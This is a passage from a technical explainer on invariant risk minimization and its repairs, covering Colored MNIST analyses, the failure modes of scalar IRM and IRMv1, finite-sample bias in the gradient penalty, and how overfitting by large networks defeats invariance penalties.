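Each environment is described by a pair (α, β_e), where the digit's error rate α is fixed across environments and the color's error rate β_e varies. In the original Colored MNIST, the training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9).

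Full IRM lets the classifier be any function of the representation. A representation of a two-bit input can only group the four possible inputs, so Kamath and colleagues check all 15 groupings to see which ones give every group the same average label in every environment. For the squared loss, the only predictors that pass are (1 − 2α)X₁, which uses the digit alone, and the constant 0. Any two environments with different values of β_e are enough to rule out the rest.

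Scalar IRM restricts the classifier to a multiplier w. IRMv1 approximates this version and becomes identical to it as λ goes to infinity. Every predictor that satisfies the full constraint also satisfies the scalar one, because a better multiplier would also be a better classifier, but some predictors satisfy only the scalar constraint. Allowing a linear classifier on many features doesn't remove this difference, since the set of feasible predictors stays the same.

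The difference between the practical penalty and true invariance does not matter in the linear Gaussian model. When the labels are equally common, the best classifier on a single Gaussian feature multiplies that feature by a constant, so the two constraints agree. This argument does not apply to the two-bit model, because its features are not Gaussian.

### How errors cancel

Let φ be the predictor's output. With the squared loss ½(wφ − Y)², the derivative with respect to w at w = 1 is zero when

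E[(φ − Y)φ] = 0 in every training environment

The full constraint requires the error φ − Y to average to zero at each value of φ. The scalar condition requires only that the errors, weighted by the predictions, average to zero overall. Predictions that are too high on some inputs can therefore offset predictions that are too low on others.

Adding more environments doesn't prevent this. The probabilities of the four inputs change linearly with β_e, so the left side of the condition is also linear in β_e. If it is zero at two values of β_e, it is zero at all of them.

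Léon Bottou, one of the IRM paper's authors, worked out the solutions for symmetric predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. These have the form φ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. With a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e, the condition becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab_e = w₁a + w₂b_e

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a, which gives the two predictors that full IRM allows. Otherwise

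w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²))

These two extra solutions use the color. They exist only if a² > ½, which means α below 0.146 or above 0.854.

### A success and a failure

In the original Colored MNIST, a is 0.5, so there are no extra symmetric solutions. Scalar IRM finds the digit-only predictor, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. ERM relies on color and has a loss of 0.985 in the test environment.

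Now let the digit be more reliable, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). Both are then cases in which the digit predicts the label better than the color does, so the problem looks easier. The losses are:

| Method | Predictor | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69X₁ + 0.25X₂ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
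| Scalar IRM | 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 as ERM's test loss, but that is the loss of their ERM predictor at (0.1, 0.8). The order of the methods is the same either way.)

Scalar IRM relies on the color more than ERM does. When the digit and color both indicate +1, it predicts 0.96, while the true average label is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. When the digit indicates +1 and the color −1, it predicts 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The small overestimate on common inputs cancels the larger underestimate on rare ones, so the penalty is zero. In the test environment, the true averages are 0 and 0.98. Both predictions are far off, but the errors cancel again and the penalty remains zero.

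Extra environments only affect which zero-penalty predictor has the lowest total loss. Among the symmetric zero-penalty predictors, the color-using one beats the digit-only one whenever the average β_e is below about 0.29. Increasing λ doesn't help either. Kamath and colleagues show that as λ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar predictor and relies increasingly on color.

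The failure affects the predictor's confidence but not its accuracy. In the extra solutions, w₁ is always larger in magnitude than w₂, so the digit still determines the sign of the prediction, and all three trained predictors in the table are right 90% of the time. The same thing happens with the logistic loss, but only when α is below 0.077.

### Solutions without the symmetry

Kamath and colleagues solve only for symmetric predictors, and this understates the problem. Add to w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ a term equal to s when the two bits agree and t when they differ. The scalar condition then holds for every β_e if

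w₁² + w₂² + (s² + t²)/2 = w₁a

2w₁w₂a + a(s² − t²)/2 = w₂

With two equations and four unknowns, the solutions form a continuous surface instead of four isolated points. For example, when α = 0.15, just above Bottou's cutoff, and β_e equals 0.1 and 0.2, the predictor with w₁ = 0.65, w₂ = 0.12, s = 0.17 and t = 0 has zero penalty. Its average training loss is 0.228, compared with 0.255 for the digit-only predictor, but its loss rises to 0.320 when β_e is 0.9.

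Solving the problem over the whole surface shows that scalar IRM selects the digit-only predictor only if the absolute value of the average b_e is at most |1 − 2a²|/a. For α = 0.1, the average β_e must be between about 0.33 and 0.67. The bound reaches 1 when α is 0.25, so 25% label noise, the level used in the original Colored MNIST, is the lowest at which scalar IRM is safe for every color frequency.

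The failure case above is unaffected, because its color-using predictor has the lowest loss on the whole surface. This holds for any number of environments with α = 0.1 and an average β_e below about 0.26. When the average is between 0.26 and 0.33, the best zero-penalty predictor is asymmetric and also uses the color.

### In trained networks

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on images, using the fully connected architecture from the original experiments and running 100 repetitions with random hyperparameters and training splits. Arjovsky and colleagues had used test performance to choose hyperparameters for IRM but not for ERM, so Kamath and colleagues compared the whole distribution of results instead.

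On the original Colored MNIST with the squared loss, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, though slightly higher than the digit-only predictor. On the failure case, the two methods had about the same test loss, whereas IRMv1 would have done worse than ERM if training had found the exact solution. For both methods, the network with the best training objective did about as well on the test data as always predicting 0.

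The exact analysis assumes a network that classifies every digit correctly and an optimizer that finds the global minimum. A second architecture, which processes the gray image and the color in separate branches, comes closer to the two-bit model. IRMv1's disadvantage was easier to see with this architecture, especially when color was the stable property and the digit the misleading one. The disadvantage was generally less visible with the logistic loss. The experiments are therefore good evidence that IRMv1 can lose its advantage over ERM, but weaker evidence that it does additional harm in practice.

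### Invariant, but the wrong predictor

Full IRM can also go wrong when the training environments identify every invariance correctly. In Kamath and colleagues' second example, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and X₁ is uniform in every environment. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3.

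They construct the label so that its average is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, whatever θ is. Given both, the average depends on θ. A symbolic check of all 511 groups of inputs confirms that an invariant predictor can use X₁ or X₂ but not both. The squared losses are

0.3X₁: 0.47

0.3X₂: 0.47 + 0.09θ

If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ is 0 less often there, so it carries more information. IRM then selects 0.3X₂ because its training loss is lower than that of 0.3X₁. But as θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and the predictor's loss approaches 0.5, no better than always predicting 0. The worst-case loss of 0.3X₁ is lower.

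Even requiring the whole distribution of the label given the representation to be invariant would not exclude 0.3X₂. Requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every environment would exclude it, and the invariant features in the Gaussian model meet that requirement by definition. Kamath and colleagues consider the joint requirement too strict for some problems, because no representation can meet it when the share of each label differs between environments.

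A simpler addition is to require equal losses as well as invariance, which here excludes 0.3X₂ and leaves 0.3X₁ as the best remaining predictor. Whether to add this requirement depends on which changes one expects, because it can exclude the right predictor elsewhere, as it did in the regression example where the label noise varied. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows that V-REx can also fail when only the distribution of the invariant features shifts, if some values of those features have noisier labels than others.

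### Repairs that restore the missing equation

For the squared loss, a predictor with zero scalar penalty satisfies E[φ²] = E[φY], so its loss is ½(1 − E[φY]). In the two-bit problem, E[φY] = w₁a + w₂b_e. Requiring E[φY] to be the same in two environments with different b_e forces w₂ to zero, and the digit-only predictor then has the lowest loss. Several proposed repairs add this requirement in different ways.

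The most direct is a reciprocal objective that Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, call MRI. IRM fixes the average label given the prediction, and MRI instead fixes the average prediction given the label. Its practical version, MRI-v1, minimizes the training loss subject to

E[φY] being equal in all training environments

Huh and Baidya argue that IRMv1 fails because it never compares environments with one another. It sets E[φY] equal to E[φ²] in each environment, but E[φ²] can change from one environment to the next. They also argue that no restricted class of classifiers can avoid this. That claim is too strong for the two-bit problem, where adding a cubic term to the multiplier makes the penalty nonzero for the color-using predictor in the table. The predictor's errors cancel when weighted by φ but not when weighted by φ³.

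For a linear predictor, the MRI-v1 constraint is linear, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is global. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all d_e environmental features if there are more than d_e environments in general position. The proof does not require Gaussian features or equal variances. In the earlier example with two countries and one background feature, unequal variances let IRM keep the blend 3z_c + z_e. MRI-v1 excludes this blend because the average of prediction times label is 5 in one country and 6 in the other.

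They also tested a version of Colored MNIST like the failure case, with 10% label noise and a color that matched the label 100% and 80% of the time in training and 10% in the test. They enforced each constraint in two ways: with the usual squared penalty, and with an augmented Lagrangian, which accumulates a correction for past violations and so doesn't need a huge λ. The results, averaged over ten initializations, were:

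| Method | Test loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.40 | 86 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90 |

With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to predicting 0 for every image. The better optimizer fixed its accuracy, but its loss stayed well above MRI-v1's, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. The two-bit analysis predicts this higher loss for a network that still uses the color.

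A drawback of MRI-v1 is that it requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The three-variable regression example that introduced IRM violates this requirement. In that example, the constraint allows only multiples of X₂ − 2X₁, which are uncorrelated with Y, so MRI-v1 predicts 0 for every input. On two photograph datasets, VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither MRI-v1 nor IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM.

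Combining IRMv1 with V-REx is another way to add the equation, because when the gradient penalty is zero, equal losses imply equal values of E[φY]. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider the training environments (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4). The color-using predictor has the same zero gradient penalty as the digit-only one and a lower average loss, so no weighting of those two terms can make the digit-only predictor optimal. But the color-using predictor's losses in the two environments are 0.12 and 0.22, while the digit-only predictor's loss is 0.18 in both. Adding the variance of the losses as a third term makes the digit-only predictor reachable, and they prove that the combination recovers IRM's invariant predictors for every α in the two-bit problem. Since a third term makes the weights even harder to tune, they also propose an optimizer that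 adjusts the weights during training.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) matches both the gradients and the Hessians (the matrices of second derivatives) of the loss across environments. Without the Hessian part, its penalty reduces to IRMv1's wherever the average gradient is zero. For a scalar multiplier and the squared loss, the second derivative is E[φ²], so the Hessian part penalizes differences in E[φ²] between environments. In the failure case, E[φ²] differs between environments for the color-using predictor (0.70 and 0.67) but is 0.64 in both for the digit-only one.

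None of these repairs helps when there are too few environments. In the two-country cow example, the output of the predictor that uses the background has the same joint distribution with the label in both countries, so none of the repairs rules it out, and neither did the variance penalty that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyzed.

### Repairs that change how the gradient is measured

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, keep the linear classifier but measure its distance from the optimum differently. For a representation φ with several features, let w_e be the best weights in environment e and let I_e = E[φφᵀ] be the Gram matrix, which records the size of the features and how they overlap. There are three natural penalties:

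‖w − w_e‖²

‖I_e^{1/2}(w − w_e)‖²

‖I_e(w − w_e)‖²

Arjovsky and colleagues rejected the plain distance because of the three-variable example. Suppose the representation consists of X₁ and cX₂. As c shrinks to zero, the representation approaches the correct one, but the best weight on the second feature grows without limit, and so does the penalty. They instead used the last version, which equals the squared gradient up to a constant factor. Khezeli and colleagues use the middle version and call the result IRMv2. For the squared loss, this penalty equals how much retraining the classifier in environment e would lower the loss there.

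The IRMv1 penalty lies between the IRMv2 penalty times the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix I_e and the IRMv2 penalty times the largest, up to a constant factor. If a feature is almost always zero, the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, and the IRMv1 penalty can be very small even when the feature's weight is badly wrong. This happens in Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear construction, where the representation includes the background only on rare, unfamiliar samples. Khezeli and colleagues prove that the Gram matrix is badly conditioned there, but they don't prove that IRMv2 would reject the fake predictor. The excess loss is also small, because it comes almost entirely from rare samples.

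IRMv2 doesn't fix the two-bit failure. The color-using predictor has w equal to w_e in every environment, so all three penalties are zero. Khezeli and colleagues' guarantee for linear data still requires more than d_e environments.

The experiments give IRMv2 little support. In a synthetic test modeled on cows and camels, IRMv2 had error rates of 45%, 35% and 23% in the three environments, against 43%, 50% and 42% for ERM. But a reference model trained on data without the misleading correlations did no better than ERM, so IRMv2's lower error in the second and third environments is hard to attribute to invariance. On Colored MNIST with the color reversed, IRMv2 reached 9.8% accuracy, the same as ERM, with models selected on the training environments. With models selected on the test environment, IRMv2 reached 20.9% and IRMv1 63.3%.

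A more recent penalty squares the derivative for each example before averaging, so errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* uses it because it is linear in the data distribution, which allows REx-style extrapolation to environments beyond those in training. One version, mm-IRMv1, minimizes the largest extrapolated penalty, and the other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

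Both mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 did better than IRMv1 on most measures in synthetic regressions with similar training environments. In one set-up, mm-IRMv1 cut the squared error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. The gains on images were smaller. With v-IRMv1, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1% on Colored MNIST and from 75.5% to 75.9% on PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings. The PACS result was still below ERM's 76.7%.

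However, squaring each example's derivative also penalizes unavoidable label noise. In Kamath and colleagues' failure case, the new penalty is 0.23 in both training environments for the digit-only predictor, but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the predictor that uses the color. Unless the extrapolation is very strong, minimizing the new objective still selects the wrong predictor.

Wang, He and Cui (2026) explain in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* why penalties respond so differently to λ. They borrow a method from the physics of phase transitions and expand each objective around the point where a misleading feature has zero weight. In their simplest model, that weight is the product of two parameters, one for each layer. A penalty that is quadratic in these parameters can remove the feature completely at a finite λ, while a quartic penalty only shrinks it.

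In such a network, the gradient is proportional to the product of the two parameters when that product is small, so the squared gradient is quartic in the parameters. In the two-bit problem, adding a small color weight w₂ to the digit-only predictor changes the gradient by about (2a² − 1)b_e·w₂. The factor 2a² − 1 is zero at Bottou's cutoff, so near that level of label noise IRMv1 barely penalizes a small color weight. This local analysis doesn't cover the failure case, where the best zero-penalty predictor is far from the digit-only one.

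## What happens with a limited number of samples

The failures described so far occur even with unlimited data from each training environment. With a finite training set, estimated correlations differ between environments even when the true ones are equal, and a large network can bring the penalty to zero by memorizing its training examples.

### Sampling noise and exact invariance

Kamath and colleagues show the effect of noise in their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. In three training environments, the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while the color disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Scalar IRM, which lets the classifier only rescale the prediction, correctly selects the digit-only predictor 0.5X₁. To imitate a finite sample, they then change the digit and color error rates slightly, to

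(0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302)

Samples of several thousand images per environment would typically produce deviations of this size. Scalar IRM now selects the predictor that always outputs 0.

For a symmetric predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, each environment's constraint is an ellipse through the origin in the plane of w₁ and w₂. With the exact error rates, all three ellipses also pass through (0.5, 0), the digit-only predictor. The perturbed ellipses narrowly miss that point and share only the origin. Allowing asymmetric predictors adds no other solution for these numbers.

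IRMv1 penalizes violations of invariance instead of forbidding them, so it can still select a predictor with small violations. In the perturbed environments, the digit-only predictor's derivatives are −0.005, 0.005 and 0.001, so its penalty is only 0.000051. Its summed loss is 1.126, against 1.5 for the zero predictor, so the zero predictor cannot minimize the IRMv1 objective until λ exceeds about 7,300. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 gave similar solutions on the exact and perturbed environments when λ was small. As λ grew, the solution on the perturbed environments changed abruptly to the zero predictor. They suggest that λ should increase with the sample size at a suitable rate.

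Full IRM, with its unrestricted classifier, is harder to adapt to limited samples. Kamath and colleagues propose letting the classifier's loss exceed the lowest achievable loss in each environment by a small ε, but they leave open how to do this in practice. One obstacle is that the best unrestricted classifier on a sample of photographs can memorize each photograph's label, so comparing a predictor with it is a poor test of invariance.

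### The bias in the squared gradient

The noise in the penalty also has a direction. Take a fixed predictor φ and let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the multiplier w. For the squared loss ½(wφ − Y)², this is gᵢ = (φᵢ − yᵢ)φᵢ at w = 1. If the gᵢ have mean g and variance v, the average ĝ over n independent examples satisfies

E[ĝ²] = g² + v/n

The squared average therefore overstates g² by v/n. For the digit-only predictor, g is 0 and v is 0.1875, while v is 0 for the zero predictor. This bias favors predictors with small outputs. Once λ exceeds two thirds of the number of examples per environment, the zero predictor has a better expected score than the digit-only one.

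This also gives a suitable rate for λ in the two-bit problem. To enforce the constraint, λ must grow without limit, but it must grow more slowly than n so that λ·v/n shrinks to zero. Setting λ to √n meets both conditions.

Splitting the batch removes the bias. If ĝ_A and ĝ_B are the average derivatives on two separate halves, they are independent, so

E[ĝ_A · ĝ_B] = E[ĝ_A] · E[ĝ_B] = g²

Ahuja and colleagues use a variant of this in their analysis of sample sizes. They pair up the examples in each environment, multiply the two derivatives in each pair, and average the products. This estimate is also unbiased, and standard probability bounds apply to it because it is a plain average. But it is much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.0084 for the digit-only predictor at 1,000 examples, compared with 0.0004 for the product of two half-batch averages. Both estimates can be negative, although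 the quantity they estimate cannot.

The independence holds only for a predictor chosen without using these examples. A network trained on both halves can fit the noise in both.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Ahuja and colleagues relax the exact constraint, accepting any predictor whose estimated penalty is at most some ε. Among these, they choose the one with the lowest training loss.

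The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent terms is likely to be from its mean. Suppose no derivative exceeds L′ in absolute value. Each product of two derivatives then lies between −L′² and L′². With N examples in total, the probability that the estimated penalty of one predictor is wrong by more than ε/2 is at most

2·exp(−N·ε²/(16·L′⁴))

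If there are K candidate predictors, multiplying this by K bounds the probability that any estimate is that far off. Keeping the total below δ requires

N ≥ (16·L′⁴/ε²)·log(2K/δ)

Their Proposition 5 states that, for linear models with enough sufficiently different environments, this many samples put the selected predictor's coefficient vector within √ε of the ideal predictor's. Halving that distance means dividing ε by four, which takes 16 times as many samples.

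The constants are very pessimistic. If predictions and labels lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is (φ − Y)², L′ is 4. With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the formula then requires about 430 million examples. The result is useful for showing that the required number of examples grows as 1/ε².

Under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes, ERM and IRM have nearly the same bounds on the number of samples they need. When the set of candidate predictors is large, IRM's bound exceeds ERM's only by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

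The results extend to labels that are polynomials of the causal features. A polynomial of degree p is linear in the products of up to p variables, so the linear argument applies to a longer list of inputs. With d original inputs, the list has on the order of d^p entries, and the number of environments must grow at the same rate. For 784 pixels and p = 2, this means about 600,000 environments.

Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof of Proposition 5. In the conference version, Ahuja and colleagues claimed that every solution is an exact multiple of the ideal predictor. This can't be true in general when the penalty is allowed to be as large as ε. Making the ideal predictor depend very slightly on color keeps the penalty below ε and lowers the training loss, so the method selects the altered predictor over the ideal one if it is among the candidates.

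The corrected proposition guarantees only closeness to the ideal predictor, and it needs a stronger assumption about the environments. The old assumption required the environments to differ in enough directions. The new one also requires a minimum amount of variation for every predictor farther than √ε from the ideal one. Much of the result follows from this assumption, because it is close to assuming that distant predictors have a large true penalty. The revised main text also drops the claim that d² samples are enough for linear models and d^(2p) for polynomial ones. Ahuja and colleagues say that their main findings, including the 1/ε² rate, are unchanged.

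### Colored MNIST with more and less data

Ahuja and colleagues tested how the sample size matters on four versions of Colored MNIST:

- In the anti-causal version, which is the original dataset, the color depends on the final label.
- In the confounded version, the color depends on the random noise that flips the label.
- The hybrid version uses the anti-causal rule 80% of the time and the confounded rule otherwise.
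- In the covariate-shift version, the labels have no noise, and the correlation comes from including some combinations of digit and color more often than others.

The table gives test errors in percent, with ERM first and IRM second, averaged over ten trials.

| Training samples | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 | 47.3 / 42.8 |
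| 5,000 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 | 23.9 / 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 15.8 / 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 | 9.9 / 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |

In the first three versions, a perfect digit-only classifier would have an error of 25%. With up to 5,000 samples, IRM did not really improve on ERM. Its advantage appeared at 10,000 samples and kept growing with more data, which barely helped ERM. Under covariate shift, neither method was clearly better. Both improved steadily, because the digit determines the label there and a network that recognizes digits well does not need the color.

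The confounded version was the hardest for IRM. In this version, color indicates whether the noise has flipped the label, so it helps predict the label only in combination with the digit. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that overcoming confounding may take more samples.

These experiments are fairer than the original ones in one respect, because the penalty weight was chosen with held-out data from the training environments instead of the test environment. But ERM made 100 passes through the data, while IRM always took 1,000 steps with batches of 512 images, which is several hundred passes through a dataset of 1,000 images and only about ten through one of 60,000. Some of the improvement with sample size may therefore come from less memorization of each image as well as better estimates of the penalty.

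In regressions with ten inputs, more data did not always help IRM. In the anti-causal version, the squared error in its coefficients fell from 0.82 with 50 samples to 0.53 with 1,000, then stayed there up to 2,000. ERM's error leveled off at about 0.77. The largest penalty weight tried was 0.1, and choosing the weight using data from the training environments favors small values, so IRM's remaining error may not be due to a shortage of samples.

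### Why the guarantees and the failures are compatible

Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM succeeds with a finite amount of data. This is compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof that it fails with unlimited data, because the two proofs use different assumptions about the environments and the predictors.

| | Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee | Linear failure (Theorem 5.1) | Non-linear failure (Theorem 6.1) |
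|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | At least 2d for linear models, on the order of d^p for polynomials | At most d_e | Any number that leaves the test backgrounds uncovered |
| Map from features to input | Linear | Linear | Any injective function |
| Candidate predictors | Linear or polynomial | Linear | Any function |
| Samples | Finite | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The number of inputs d is at least the total number of invariant and environmental features, so 2d is always greater than the number of environmental features, d_e. With three invariant and six environmental features, the guarantee requires at least 18 environments, while the linear failure requires six or fewer.

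The non-linear failure depends on a predictor that switches to using the background only when the background is unfamiliar, which no linear function can do. Ahuja and colleagues leave the case where features map non-linearly to the input for future work. Even if such a predictor were a candidate, its penalty in the earlier example is at most about 10⁻¹³, so detecting that penalty at a rate of 1/ε² would take roughly 10²⁶ samples.

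The guarantee also excludes predictors with coefficients close to zero, which rules out the collapse in Kamath and colleagues' example. In that example, a tolerance of 0.00002 on the average squared derivative would be enough to readmit the digit-only predictor.

Neither set of theorems covers the Colored MNIST experiments, which use a neural network and only two environments.

Ahuja and colleagues add that the environments must overlap once the right features have been extracted. If one environment contains photographs of birds and the other contains sketches, and their representations have no values in common, the two can't be compared and IRM offers no advantage.

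### When the network fits every example

All these bounds assume a limited set of candidate predictors. A large network can fit any labels, including random ones, and the penalty then stops working.

For the squared loss, the penalty in environment e, measured on its n training examples, is

ĝₑ² = [(1/n) Σᵢ (φᵢ − yᵢ)φᵢ]²

If the network fits every example exactly, φᵢ = yᵢ and every term is zero, so the penalty and the loss are both zero in every environment. A network that does this by memorizing photographs is a global minimum of the ERM objective and, for every λ, of the IRMv1 objective, whether it uses the animal or the grass on new photographs.

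The penalty fades before the fit is perfect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

ĝₑ² ≤ 2·R̂ₑ·(1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ²

where R̂ₑ is the average training loss, with each example's loss equal to ½(φᵢ − yᵢ)². For labels of ±1 and a nearly perfect fit, the last factor is close to 1, so the penalty is at most about twice the training loss. At a training loss of one millionth, even λ = 10,000 adds no more than 0.02 per environment.

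Splitting the batch doesn't help, because the derivative is zero on each half. The V-REx penalty is also zero, because all the losses are zero and therefore equal. The extrapolated penalty in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* is zero too, because every example's derivative is zero.

With the logistic loss, the penalty never reaches exactly zero, but it shrinks quickly as the network becomes more confident. If every training example has a score of 10 in favor of its correct label, the penalty is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

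Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) also conclude in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM degenerates to ERM when the network overfits, and they consider this the main reason IRM performs poorly with deep models. It can't be the only reason, because the failures that Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues found do not involve overfitting.

### Why fitting every example brings back the background

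Many networks fit the data, and a zero penalty doesn't determine which of them training will find. Training might still find an invariant one, but Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some high-dimensional problems it almost certainly won't.

Their model has two training environments, with equally common labels and

x = y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s + Gaussian noise

The vector μ_c is the stable signal, and the perpendicular vector μ_s is the misleading one. Only θ differs between environments. With one misleading direction and two environments, IRM should succeed given unlimited data, according to the linear analysis, so any failure must come from the limited number of samples.

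Linear classifiers of the form w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ are weighted sums of the training examples. When there are very many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. If these vectors are scaled to a length of about 1 and the two signals are much weaker, the score of training example i in favor of its correct label is roughly its weight βᵢ. A classifier that gets every training example right therefore has to give every example a positive weight.

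Let B₁ and B₂ be the total weights of the two environments. The misleading signal in w is proportional to θ₁B₁ + θ₂B₂. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = ½, removing that signal requires B₂ = −2B₁, so one of the totals must be negative. No classifier of this form can fit all the examples without using the background.

Theorem 1 makes this precise for classifiers that separate the training data by some minimum margin, which can be arbitrarily small. The margin is the distance from the examples to the decision boundary, relative to the typical length of an input. For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

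- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the data.
- Every classifier that a learning method derives from the data and that separates them by the required margin has an error of at least 50% for some θ between −1 and 1.
- A different method, which doesn't fit all the training examples, has an error below any chosen target for every θ in that range.

An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, since μ_c is one. But the directions of the signals are random and there are far more dimensions than examples, so no method can tell this classifier apart from the other classifiers that separate the data.

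The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that every large model faces one. The number of dimensions has to be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples, and the misleading signal has to be stronger than the stable one by a factor that depends on the margin. If the two environments are the same size, θ₂ also has to be positive or barely negative, because positive weights can cancel the misleading signal when the correlation is clearly reversed in one training environment. The result covers all values of θ₂ only when the second environment is thousands of times smaller than the first, because its examples then carry too little weight. Wald and colleagues believe the result extends to non-linear classifiers, but they don't prove it.

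IRMv1 is among the methods affected. For the logistic loss and separable data, Wald and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of the weights and let it shrink to zero. The IRMv1 solution then approaches the classifier with the largest possible margin, whatever the value of λ. Both the loss and the gradient penalty depend mainly on the examples closest to the boundary, so moving the boundary away from those examples lowers both. This result applies to the minimum of the objective and doesn't describe the path that gradient descent takes.

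In simulations with 800 examples from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0, IRMv1 and four other methods were more robust than ERM when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, these five methods began to fit every training example and lost their advantage, and IRMv1's results became essentially the same as ERM's.

### Keeping the penalty informative

Wald and colleagues' successful method measures invariance on data that the main classifiers haven't seen. It splits each environment's examples in half and uses the first halves to build one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂. It then uses the second halves to choose a combination v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ whose average output on positive examples is the same in both environments. This second stage chooses only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, so it has little room to overfit.

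With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = ½, the method gives roughly w₂ − ½w₁, which cancels the misleading signal and keeps half of the stable signal. In the theorem's setting, this classifier misclassifies most of the examples used to build w₁, because their weights are negative, but it classifies new examples from the same environment correctly.

They also tried a two-stage method on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They penalized differences in the false negative rate between backgrounds. With 1,000 or more features, a one-stage classifier fitted all the training data and the penalty had no effect. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The gain is modest, and because both stages used the whole training set, the experiment doesn't test the benefit of holding data back.

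In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also split the data, and their error bound includes a term that grows with the weight on the invariance penalty.

Another approach is to limit what the network can memorize. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that large networks are easier to train, but that their capacity to overfit undermines IRM. They propose training a large network under a sparsity constraint, so that it can use only a small part of its capacity.

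Lin, Dong and colleagues instead change how the penalty measures invariance. IRMv1 evaluates a single classifier, although a small sample may be compatible with many. Their method, Bayesian IRM, uses a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible classifier given the data. If the features are invariant, the posterior should be the same in every environment (*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, 2024). Lin and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier versions of IRM on four datasets.

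A posterior can account for uncertainty in a small sample, but it can't recover information that memorization has removed. Suppose the classifier is a single multiplier w, the loss is squared error and the labels are ±1. If the network fits all n examples in an environment, the total squared error for any w is n(w − 1)², whichever features the network uses, so the posterior is the same for an invariant network as for one that relies on the grass.

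Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, compute a posterior over possible sets of invariant features for problems in which the candidate causes are measured directly. With few samples, this posterior can include several plausible sets, whereas an exact constraint might leave only the zero predictor.

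## How much the invariant features say about the label

In the Gaussian model, the background improves predictions even for a learner that already knows everything about the animal. Many real datasets are different. People who label photographs look at the animal, so once its shape is clear, the grass adds nothing. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that IRM can fail on such data too, for a different reason. (Ahuja was also the first author of the paper on sample sizes.)

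### Fully and partially informative features

The invariant features are **fully informative** if, in every environment, the label is independent of the rest of the input given those features. They are **partially informative** if this fails in at least one environment.

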